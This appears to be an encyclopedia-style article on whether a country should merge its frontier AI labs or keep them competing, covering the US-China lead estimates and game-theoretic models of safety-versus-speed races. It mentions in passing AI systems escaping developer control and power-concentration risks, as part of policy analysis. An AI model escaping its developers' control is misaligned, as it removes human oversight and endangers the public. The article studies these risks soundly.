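# One National AI Champion or Several Competing Firms in a Race Between States

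## The choice between one firm, several firms and a single project

Industrial policy, competition law and AI safety all bear on how many developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) a country should have. A state that faces a foreign rival in AI can leave its firms to compete with one another, hold them all to the same rules, back or create one private firm as a *national champion*, or combine their work in one project under state control. The debate mostly concerns the United States, where several firms race one another to build the best models while Chinese firms follow some months behind. Some people want fewer American developers because rivalry at home may push firms to build dangerous systems in a hurry. Others think this rivalry put the United States ahead.

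### Frontier labs and the prize for arriving first

A frontier lab is a firm or institute that builds the most capable general AI models of its time. A general model can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas older systems each did one narrow job. Few organisations can build frontier models, because the inputs are scarce. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) writes that these inputs include capacity at the most advanced chip factories, the lithography machines they use, electricity, capital spending of up to $9 trillion over five years, and an elite of engineers and data scientists that he numbers in the hundreds.

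Much of that list depends on computing power, or compute, which is determined by how many specialised chips a lab can run and how fast they are. A lab uses compute to train larger models, run more experiments and serve customers. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks compute will probably decide the contest with China, and estimates that the leading chips from the US firm Nvidia are five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei. Compute also explains part of the appeal of consolidation, meaning any reduction in the number of independent labs in a country. Three labs with 100,000 chips each can train three mid-sized models at a time, whereas one lab with 300,000 chips can put three times as much compute into a single model.

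Safety effort is the work a lab does to keep its models from causing serious harm. It includes testing for dangerous abilities, training models to refuse certain requests, researching how to keep capable systems under human control, protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, and holding a model back when the tests go badly. All of this takes staff, chips and time that the lab could put into its next model. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), guesses that US labs test more thoroughly than Chinese ones and that this could account for about a month of delay. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that this Chinese model refused none of ten tasks in building software exploits and answered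 sensitive biological questions at a higher rate than the US models in the same test.

A head start of a few months matters because AI is improving so fast. Models are often measured by the length of the software tasks, in hours of human work, that they complete half the time. This length doubles about every four months, according to scaling01. At that rate, a lab six months ahead has a model that can handle tasks $2^{6/4} \approx 2.8$ times as long as its rival's model can. A lead may also grow over time, since labs have begun to use their models to speed up work on the next ones. Anthropic, a US frontier lab with a stake in the outcome, adds a political reason. It regards the Chinese Communist Party as the regime most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarian rule.

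Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues against the belief that the United States can lock in dominance through chips, cloud computing and frontier models. Rhodium expects secure access to raw materials and trustworthy connected devices to matter far more in the 2030s than model performance at any one moment. If that is right, being first in AI is worth less, and a country has less reason to make sacrifices for it.

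### Four arrangements

The United States currently has several independent firms competing with one another. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in early June 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol thirty days later. A company that delays a release for another month of testing gives its competitors a month in which they don't have to compete with its new model.

The firms can also stay separate under a speed limit that binds every domestic lab. An order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 comes close to this. According to Ferguson, it asks some AI companies to submit powerful new models for government review 30 days before release, but the review is voluntary. If it were compulsory for every lab, each would lose the same 30 days and none would fall behind its domestic rivals. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a similar measure. Ferguson also points to the nuclear industry,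 where every US nuclear utility joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

A private champion could be formed by merging Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division into one company with one board, one stock of chips and one release schedule. It would still sell to customers and answer to shareholders. The state might do no more than approve the merger through its competition authority, or it might go much further and direct contracts, chips and electricity to a single favoured company until the other labs stopped competing.

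A single state-led project would put the same people and chips under government direction. Officials would decide when to train a larger model, when to pause and who could use the result. Supporters often cite the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the US atomic bomb. The fullest comparison of one project with several labs is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches humans across the board.) Forethought notes that even with a single state project, many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell access to them.

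A merger, a state favourite and a nationalised programme each leave one main developer, but with different owners and motives. A merged firm has no domestic rival, but its shareholders still want growth and foreign competitors can still take its customers. A state favourite is also private, but it depends on officials for its position and so has reason to please them. Those officials have tied their policy to the firm, which gives them a motive to protect it from failure and perhaps from scrutiny. Smaller labs may survive alongside it and grow again if the state withdraws its support. A nationalised programme is publicly funded and need not sell anything, so its pace depends on whether the politicians in charge want caution, victory over the rival state or something else. Forethought expects such a programme to be more bureaucratic than separate firms, and notes that teams inside it might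 keep racing each other.

A region can also have only one developer even without a policy of consolidation. Ferguson considers France's Mistral the only real European AI company, and in June 2026 he found its best model in 114th place on a public ranking.

### The two-level race in late 2026

Ferguson sees two barely controlled races, one among about five companies ("perhaps just two—at most a dozen") and one between two superpowers. Together they form a two-level race, in which each state's side may itself consist of competing firms. The levels affect each other. In May 2026 Trump postponed an earlier version of the review order at the last moment, telling reporters that it would get in the way of America's lead over China. Both countries have kept racing while voicing worries about the risks, according to the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

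The main American labs are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX AI also working on very large models. The Chinese labs that scaling01 tracks are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. Alibaba is an established giant that plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, while Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had a market value of $65 billion by July. China has no single champion at the frontier either, though its government backs the industry and presses for rapid deployment. After testing a Moonshot model in November 2025, CAISI noted the growing number of companies at China's frontier. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counts several organisations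 in each country near the frontier of AI capability.

The latest official estimate of the overall US lead comes from CAISI's assessment of 8 July 2026 and works out at about six months. CAISI gave GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June, a set of tests in cyber operations, software engineering, science and mathematics. It then used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together, to place each model on one scale. On that scale 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

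$$\text{odds}(\theta + \Delta) = \text{odds}(\theta) \times 10^{\Delta/400}$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's ability and $\Delta$ is the number of points added. A model that has an even chance of solving a task would solve it ten times in eleven if it gained 400 points. GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, in December 2025. In cyber operations alone, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, in February 2026.

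Eight days after the assessment, Moonshot announced a stronger model, Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes the shock to American officials and executives, who had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead. A joint test by two government institutes had less alarming results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models.

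That test covered only cyber skills. Estimates of Kimi K3's overall standing come from individual analysts, including scaling01 and Interconnects (*Kimi K3*). Scaling01 used the capabilities index from Epoch AI, a research group that also uses item response theory. The table compares these estimates with Epoch's longer record and an earlier result from CAISI (2026).

| Source | Chinese models | Period or date | Months behind |
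|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best at each time | 2023 to end of 2025 | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Interconnects | Kimi K3 | On its release | 3 to 5 |

All the dated comparisons measure how long ago the US frontier was at the Chinese model's current level. Scaling01 also estimates how long Chinese labs will take to match a given US model. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, the central estimates are between eight and nine months, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5. The gap between the two countries in the same week can therefore be reported as "about five months" or "nearly nine months", depending on which measure is used.

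Unreleased models make the gap between US and Chinese labs even harder to measure. Anthropic's staff gained access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before its release. Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder, has warned that the gap may in fact be widening because US labs keep so many models to themselves, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

Some widely reported figures for the gap between US and Chinese models are differences in test scores, which depend heavily on the test. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gives 2.7 per cent, from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives roughly 3 per cent. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 92.9 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions that are easy for both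 models. On a harder task, rewriting software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview 80.1 per cent.

### Four outcomes

Choosing among the four arrangements means trading off the risk of catastrophe, the chance of staying ahead of the foreign rival, the benefit to consumers and the economy, and who ends up with power.

Catastrophe risk is the chance of harm so severe that a society might not recover, for instance because people lose control of an AI system or someone uses one to build a weapon. According to Forethought, a developer most needs to be able to slow down in the period between human-level AI and AI far beyond it. A developer with fewer domestic rivals has less reason to hurry during that period. But rivals also have reason to scrutinise each other's systems, and to publish safety research to look more responsible than the competition.

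The chance of staying ahead depends on how fast the country moves and how the rival responds. Pooling compute could speed up development, but bureaucracy and lost innovation could slow it down, and the rival might respond by pooling its own labs. The size of the lead also affects catastrophe risk, because a country that is a year ahead can pause for longer without losing its lead than one that is a month ahead. But a government that merged its labs to beat China may find it politically hard to pause.

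Consumer and economic benefit covers the price and quality of AI services and how many people can use them. Foreign models already compete with American ones on price and quality. According to Axios, Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one public comparison of text answers and cost 40 per cent less. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) named cost among the main reasons American businesses adopt Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. An American monopolist would therefore still face price competition, as long as the government allowed foreign models into the market.

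Who ends up with power is the hardest of the four to quantify. Where several labs hold systems of similar strength, each has people with the knowledge to expose another's misconduct and a commercial reason to sell its best models widely. A single project has neither check built in, and Forethought thinks this raises the risk of a coup and, at the extreme, of permanent dictatorship. It asks whether one should prefer a world in which the United States is more likely to beat China but also more likely to become a dictatorship, or a world in which both are less likely, and two people could answer differently even if they agreed on every probability involved.

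## How rivalry between firms moves resources from safety to speed

Several researchers have built formal models of the idea that a developer with fewer domestic rivals has less reason to hurry. In the simplest, several firms in one country race to build a powerful AI, with no foreign rival. Each firm chooses how much to cut corners, giving up safety work or caution to finish sooner. The researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm can gain by changing only its own. Most of these models support the idea, but the size of the effect varies a lot, and in some cases it disappears or reverses.

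### A toy contest

The contest below is an illustration invented here, not a model from the literature, and its numbers are not forecasts. There are $N$ equal firms. Firm $i$ puts a fraction $x_i$ of its effort into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's speed, and if it wins, it causes a disaster with probability $x_i$. A safe win pays the firm 1. Every other outcome pays it zero, including a rival's safe win. Its expected payoff is therefore

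$$U_i = \frac{x_i}{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_N}\,(1 - x_i).$$

Economists often use this rule for the chance of winning. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces it to Tullock (1980) and Skaperdas (1996).

More speed makes a firm likelier to win and makes its win less likely to be safe. At the best compromise a small change in $x_i$ makes no difference to the payoff. Since the firms are equal, they all make the same choice $x$, and the condition becomes $N(1-2x) = 1-x$, or

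$$x = \frac{N-1}{2N-1}.$$

When two firms compete, each puts 1/3 of its effort into speed. The fraction rises to 2/5 with three firms and 4/9 with five, but stays below 1/2 however many firms compete. Because the risk of disaster is the same whichever firm wins, this fraction, $x$, is also the probability that the race ends in disaster. That probability is 33 per cent with two firms, 40 per cent with three and 44 per cent with five.

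Most of the increase in risk comes from adding the first rival. Merging five firms into three lowers the risk by only 4 percentage points, whereas merging two into one lowers it by 33 points, to zero.

That zero is unrealistically low because the model leaves out any loss from delay. A lone firm in the model wins at any speed, so it has no reason to spend anything on speed. A real monopolist has investors and bills to pay, and would rather have its revenue sooner. Suppose the prize is worth only 1/4 to a winner that puts nothing into speed, and its value rises linearly to 1 at full speed. A lone firm then chooses $x = 0.33$, two firms choose 0.53 and five firms choose 0.59. The first rival still adds more risk than the next three combined, but the monopolist now creates as much risk as the two competing firms did when delay didn't reduce the prize.

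### Skill, enmity and what the teams know

In the toy contest, the firms are equally good at building AI, and each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drops both assumptions. In its model, each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score $c - s$ builds its AI first. That AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody.

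A team that loses to a successful rival gets a payoff of $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter $\mu$ is the importance of skill relative to risk-taking. If $\mu$ is large, differences in skill mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. If $\mu$ is close to zero, the most reckless team wins, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

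The easiest case to solve is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning goes up by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of letting another team win is worth $se$ to it. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in those cases it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster for nothing. In equilibrium the gain $se/\mu$ equals the loss $1/n$, so

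$$s = \frac{\mu}{en} \quad \text{if } \mu < en, \qquad s = 1 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, the risk of disaster $1-s$ is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Cutting corners on safety improves a team's odds of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but more rivals reduce the team's expected loss from doing so, because it is less likely to win and face the consequences.

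When each team knows only its own capability $x$, its safety level is $x/(en-e+1)$, up to a maximum of 1, so less capable teams take more risk. When every team knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the gap $\Delta$ between the best team and the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake it only by dropping just below $s - \Delta$, for a payoff of about $s - \Delta$. Letting the leader win gives the runner-up a payoff of $s(1-e)$. The runner-up therefore gains by undercutting only when $s$ exceeds $\Delta/e$, so a leader with a narrow lead has to choose a very low safety level to stay ahead.

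Armstrong and colleagues compare races between two teams with races between five, at enmity levels of 1 and 0.5. The table gives the probability of disaster at enmity 0.5, calculated from their formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, $\mu = 1$ | Five teams, $\mu = 1$ | Two teams, $\mu = 6$ | Five teams, $\mu = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
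| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

At $\mu = 1$, where taking risks helps a team a lot, going from two teams to five makes a disaster more likely whatever the teams know. At $\mu = 6$, the effect depends on what they know. Teams that know nothing take full precautions as long as $\mu$ is at least $en$, so it would take a thirteenth team to create any risk. Among teams that know only their own capability, five are safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. By the same formulas, five teams become safer than two only once $\mu$ passes about 3.8, where the risk has already fallen to about 5 per cent.

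Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases risk. Risk is lowest in every column of the table when teams have no information. Frontier labs are probably closest to the bottom row, since anyone can rank their released models, though not their unreleased ones. In that row, adding teams always increases risk.

Enmity can matter as much as the number of teams. With $\mu = 1$ and two teams that know nothing, halving the enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50 per cent to zero. Merging teams may reduce both enmity and the number of teams, because it removes a competitor and gives former rivals a common interest. Armstrong and colleagues consider merging the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. They see a case for splitting teams only in very specific situations, and even then someone would somehow have to stop the new teams from remembering each other's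 capabilities.

The model has the same weakness as the first version of the toy contest. The only drawback of safety is that a team may fall behind its rivals, so a team without rivals would choose complete safety. We therefore can't use the model to predict how careful a real monopolist would be. When Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) published *Racing to the precipice* in *AI and Society*, they added to the abstract that the findings would have to hold in more realistic models before anyone used them as a guide.

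### One pool of resources, split among more firms

In Armstrong's race, a team picks its safety level directly. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm instead divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom.

This analysis of fragmentation, the opposite of consolidation, holds the industry's total resources fixed and divides them among more firms. Each firm then devotes a larger part of its resources to speed. AGI tends to arrive sooner, and the conditional doom risk, the probability of doom given that somebody reaches AGI, goes up.

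In the toy contest, three labs with 100,000 chips each set $x = 2/5$, so they use 120,000 of their 300,000 chips for speed. If they regroup into two labs with 150,000 chips each, $x$ falls to 1/3 and they use only 100,000 chips for speed. This moves 20,000 chips from speed to safety without changing the country's total.

How the number of labs affects each lab's choice may depend on where the danger comes from. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites the fragmentation result but finds that, if each lab brings a fixed hazard of its own, the share of computing power that a lab spends on research can fall as more labs join, even though the total risk still rises.

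Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that succeeds, but firms race anyway.

A made-up example shows how that can be rational. Suppose AGI carries a 50 per cent chance of doom whoever builds it, a safe win is worth 100 to the winner, and doom means a loss of 120 for every firm. Building AGI is then worth $0.5 \times 100 - 0.5 \times 120 = -10$ to the builder, so a firm alone in the market wouldn't build it. But if two rivals are going to build it regardless, the firm faces an expected loss of 60 by staying out. If it joins, it faces the same loss plus a one-in-three chance of a prize worth 50 on average, for an expected result of about −43. Joining is the better choice as long as one more firm doesn't add much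 to the risk. In an interview about the research, Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap, which it calls the "suicide region". It uses real options analysis, which assigns a value to being able to wait before investing. In the suicide region, competition destroys that value, and firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect a loss.

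This reasoning could explain why some executives warn that AI may be catastrophic while spending billions to build it. They may believe that the race is bad for them but that dropping out alone would be worse. The same reasoning gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation. As Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris, a constraint on the whole industry reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace.

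More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on conditional doom risk depends on the number of firms. Below the critical market size, extra chips or money can make the outcome safer because a developer can fund more safety work alongside its work on capabilities, while above that size they make it more dangerous. The same government measure can therefore have opposite effects in two countries. Cutting every lab's supply of chips would delay AGI in both, but could make it riskier where only a few labs compete. Dziuda advises limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Whether the handful of American frontier labs is above or below the critical size depends on the size of the prize and the odds of doom, and nobody has measured either well.

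Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation can improve welfare "in some environments". They conclude the same about cautious public entry, in which a state-sponsored developer that puts safety first joins the race. That developer could reach AGI safely itself, and its presence could make the private firms more careful.

That second effect isn't guaranteed. If a public developer that puts a tenth of its effort into speed joins the two-firm toy contest, the private firms respond to the extra competition by raising their own share from 0.33 to 0.36, and the overall risk stays at about 33 per cent. The firms in the toy contest place no value on anyone else's safe success, so a careful competitor gives them no added reason to avoid a disaster. Firms that expected to do reasonably well if the public project succeeded would have more to lose from one. The benefit of a cautious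 entrant therefore depends partly on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity.

A private firm could also slow the race by making a convincing commitment to spend more on safety and move more slowly. According to UChicago Harris, its competitors should then slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. This happens in the two-firm toy contest, although the improvement is small. The best binding promise for one firm is to put 0.28 of its effort into speed instead of 0.33. Its rival then slows to 0.32, both firms have a better chance of a safe win, and the risk of disaster falls from 33 to 30 per cent. If the first firm halved its speed, the rival would slow only to 0.27, and the first firm would be worse off than if it had promised nothing.

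### Firms that can respond to each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, note that Armstrong's and Bueno de Mesquita's models are static: each firm makes one decision and can't revise it after seeing what the others do. Real labs watch one another for years. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can adjust their speed at every moment, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a steady rate. While the more advanced firm is beyond the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

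The two firms can race at full speed or pace, which in the simplest case means staying level with the threshold. If both firms' profits rose by 10 per cent a year at full speed, and the threshold moved at half that speed, pacing would reduce their growth by about 5 percentage points a year. When racing carries more than about a 5 per cent risk of disaster a year, both firms do better by pacing together than by racing together.

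Rivals may still fail to pace themselves. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels both racing and pacing are equilibria, so two firms that would each prefer to pace can keep racing because each expects the other to. When the risk is high, the racing equilibrium disappears, because a firm can pause on its own and count on fear of disaster to make its rival pause too. Two competing firms can therefore restrain themselves without a merger, a treaty or a regulator if the danger is great enough and they can see it, a possibility the static models don't allow for.

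*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, studies two firms that cannot restart development once they stop. If a rival's progress never reduces a firm's incentive to continue, as the paper assumes, the two firms always develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. If each firm also sees immediately when the other stops, they go no further than the point where a firm would want to stop even if its rival had already stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

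Slow or unreliable news removes this reassurance. If a firm learns only after a long delay that its rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Both firms also race to the end when each thinks it fairly likely that the other is a fanatic that will never stop, even if neither is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a related problem, in which a firm that can keep its best model secret for some time can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

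Armstrong's teams, by contrast, were safest when they knew nothing. The two results concern different kinds of knowledge. In a race where each team decides only once, a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, and it has no later chance to reciprocate if the rival holds back. When firms can keep adjusting, a firm that sees a rival slow down can safely slow down too. Frontier labs adjust all the time, which suggests that openness between them should help more than it hurts. Openness can still backfire, as in *Racing to Ruin*, where somewhat faster detection at moderate levels of trust can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

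### When competition makes firms wait

In all of these races, a firm that arrives later gets less. But a latecomer can also have an advantage if it learns from what happens to the first firm. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) include this possibility in *AI Safety and Competition* and find that competition can make firms launch too late as well as too early.

The model has two periods. A firm has a finished AI technology that is unsafe with probability $\lambda$. A safe technology earns the firm 1 in each period, and an unsafe one costs it $L$ in liability. If the firm deploys at once, everyone learns by the end of the first period whether the technology is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it isn't. The firm can instead spend the first period on beta testing, a trial before public release. The test catches an unsafe technology with probability $\beta$ and never flags a safe one.

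Choi and colleagues begin with a monopolist, which gives a better idea of what a lone firm does than a model without any cost of delay. If both periods count equally and the test catches more than half of all unsafe technologies, the monopolist skips the test and deploys immediately when

$$\lambda < \frac{1}{1+\beta L}, \qquad \text{whereas society would want this only when} \qquad \lambda < \frac{1+C}{1+C+\beta D}.$$

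Here $C$ is the benefit of a safe technology to consumers and $D$ is the total harm that an unsafe one does to society. If a test catches 80 per cent of unsafe technologies, liability is 1, $C$ is 1 and $D$ is 10, the monopolist launches without testing as long as the chance that its technology is unsafe is below 56 per cent. The best limit for society is 20 per cent. So removing every domestic rival doesn't by itself make a firm careful enough. The two limits coincide only if the law sets liability at $D/(1+C)$, which is 5 in this example.

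Choi and colleagues then add a second firm. If only one firm launches in the first period and its technology proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market, a share $k$, when the other arrives. The first firm might keep this share because data from its users improve its model, because its model helps build the next one, or because customers find it a nuisance to switch. The risks of the two technologies may be correlated, since labs build their systems in similar ways.

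Suppose that testing is perfect, the liability is 1, the risk is 52 per cent and the correlation between the technologies is one half. An immediate launch loses 0.04 on average in the first period, and a test would reveal the same information without the loss. If the two firms could coordinate, they would both test first. But if both technologies turn out to be safe, which has a probability of about 36 per cent, a firm that moves first gains an extra market share of $k - 1/2$, where $k$ is the share the first mover keeps. If the first mover keeps 65 per cent of the market, the expected gain exceeds the loss, and each firm launches at once whatever it expects the other to do. If the first mover keeps 60 per cent, a firm launches only when it expects its rival to launch too, since they would then share the first-period loss. Choi and colleagues attribute this case to the fear of missing out.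 If the first mover keeps 55 per cent, both firms wait.

This kind of race is more likely when the firms' technologies are more similar. If the technologies tend to be safe or unsafe together, a safe firm more often faces a safe rival, so an early hold on the market is worth more. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open models, which would weaken the first mover's advantage, and direct regulation where that isn't enough.

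The effect reverses when tests are poor and the technologies are very similar. Suppose the two technologies are either both safe or both unsafe, the test catches 75 per cent of unsafe ones, the first mover keeps 60 per cent of the market and the risk is 60 per cent. The table shows one firm's expected profit over the two periods, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | Rival launches now | Rival waits |
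|---|---|---|
| Firm launches now | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Firm waits | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Waiting is better for the firm whatever its rival does. If the rival launches, the firm learns whether its own technology is safe without launching itself. Both firms reason this way, so neither launches and each earns 0.07, although each would have earned 0.10 if both had launched. A single owner of both firms would launch immediately, so a merger would bring deployment forward here, the opposite of its effect in the races of Armstrong and Bueno de Mesquita.

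Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, competing firms tend to launch too early when the risk is moderate and too late when it is higher. When the risk is very high, no firm launches in the first period, with or without competition. The range of risks that counts as moderate depends on liability. An immediate launch loses money on average when the risk exceeds 50 per cent if liability is 1, and when it exceeds 10 per cent if liability is 9.

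"Too late" in this comparison means too late for the firms' combined profits, not necessarily for society. In the table's example, assuming consumers gain as much from a safe technology as the firm does, society is better off with both firms waiting if the harm from an unsafe technology exceeds about 2.4 times a firm's one-period profit from a safe one. A catastrophe would easily exceed that, so the public would benefit from the wait even though the firms' reasons were selfish.

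So more competition doesn't always mean more haste. But firms can learn from a rival's failure only if they survive it, and Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe technology before it does further damage. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but much less so for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. If no firm survives the first failure, none gains by letting another go first. Choi and colleagues also leave out spending on safety. Their firms decide when to release a finished technology, but a lab that waits to see how its rival's launch turns out may have cut corners while developing its own.

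## How the number of firms sets the pace in a calibrated race

None of these models estimates how many months, or how much risk, one more lab would add to today's race. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models equal labs racing in one country with no foreign rival. Gan calibrates the model by choosing constants that reproduce a scenario in which three labs race at full speed and run a 75 per cent risk of losing control of their AI. With the same constants, adding or removing one lab can change the race greatly.

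### Why delay can make a lab safer

The race takes place during the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses top human experts in every field. Each lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The research share $x$ is the fraction that goes to capability research. At full speed, labs put 50 per cent of their compute into capability research and 5 per cent into safety research, and customers get the rest. The takeoff period then lasts 18 months.

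Capability $F$ rises from 0 to 1 during the takeoff period, at a speed of

$$\dot{F} = \phi(F)\sqrt{xK}.$$

Here $K$ is the lab's compute, which doubles every six months, and $\phi(F)$ is the productivity of research assisted by a model of capability $F$. Research is ten times as productive at the end as at the start. Progress therefore accelerates, and a lab at full speed takes 15 months to reach the halfway point but only three more to finish. Cutting the research share from 50 to 25 per cent delays the finish by just 4.1 months, because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each level.

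Meanwhile safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, $S$, that makes every later model less dangerous. The hazard, which is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}.$$

The term $h(F)$ is the danger of using a model of capability $F$, and $k(F)\,\dot{F}$ is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. A year of safety research at the usual 5 per cent share cuts both to about 36 per cent of what they would otherwise be. The cumulative hazard $H$ is the total hazard over the whole takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. At full speed $H$ is 1.39, so the probability is 75 per cent.

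Delay gives knowledge more time to build up, but it also keeps dangerous models in use for longer. Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month, $V$, which is how much $H$ falls when labs take one month longer. At a research share of 50 per cent, the extra knowledge lowers $H$ by about 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by about 0.026, so $V$ is roughly 0.083, or 8.3 per cent a month. $V$ shrinks as labs slow down, because less danger is left to remove. At a research share of 11 per cent, it is about 5 per cent a month.

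### The hurdle for one more month

A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If none occurs, each lab ends up with a business worth $B$, and one lab also wins a prize $\Pi$, which represents commercial leadership. Lab $n$ finishes at date $T_n$ and wins the prize with probability

$$p_n = \frac{e^{-\kappa T_n}}{e^{-\kappa T_1} + \dots + e^{-\kappa T_N}}.$$

The contest sensitivity, $\kappa$, determines how much finishing early improves a lab's chances. In the calibration it is 0.075 a month, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Even with that lead over each of two rivals, a lab wins the prize only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent when all three are level.

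Each lab picks the research share that maximises its expected payoff,

$$U_n = e^{-(H_1 + \dots + H_N)/N}\; e^{-rT_n}\,(B + p_n\Pi).$$

The first factor is the chance that every lab avoids a catastrophe. $H_n$ is the cumulative hazard at lab $n$'s pace, and each lab contributes one $N$th of the industry's total. The second factor discounts future money at a rate $r$ of 0.25 per cent a month, or 3 per cent a year.

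Suppose that three labs are level and one considers finishing a month later. Discounting lowers its payoff by 0.25 per cent. Its chance of winning the prize falls by about 1.67 percentage points, and since the prize is worth three times $B$, this lowers its payoff by another 2.5 per cent. The delay also reduces the industry's hazard, but only by a third of $V$, because the other two labs haven't slowed down. The lab accepts the delay only if $V/3$ is at least 2.75 per cent, so $V$ must be at least 8.25 per cent.

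For any number of labs, the condition for stopping at a given pace is

$$\frac{V}{N} = r + \frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $\pi = \Pi/(\Pi + NB)$ is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. It is one half with three labs. The right-hand side is what Gan calls the racing hurdle, the reduction in hazard that a lab demands before it accepts one more month of delay. For three labs it has these parts:

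| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Per cent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | $r$ | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | $(N-1)r$ | 0.50 |
| Contest | $\kappa(N-1)\pi$ | 7.5 |
| Total | $Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$ | 8.3 |

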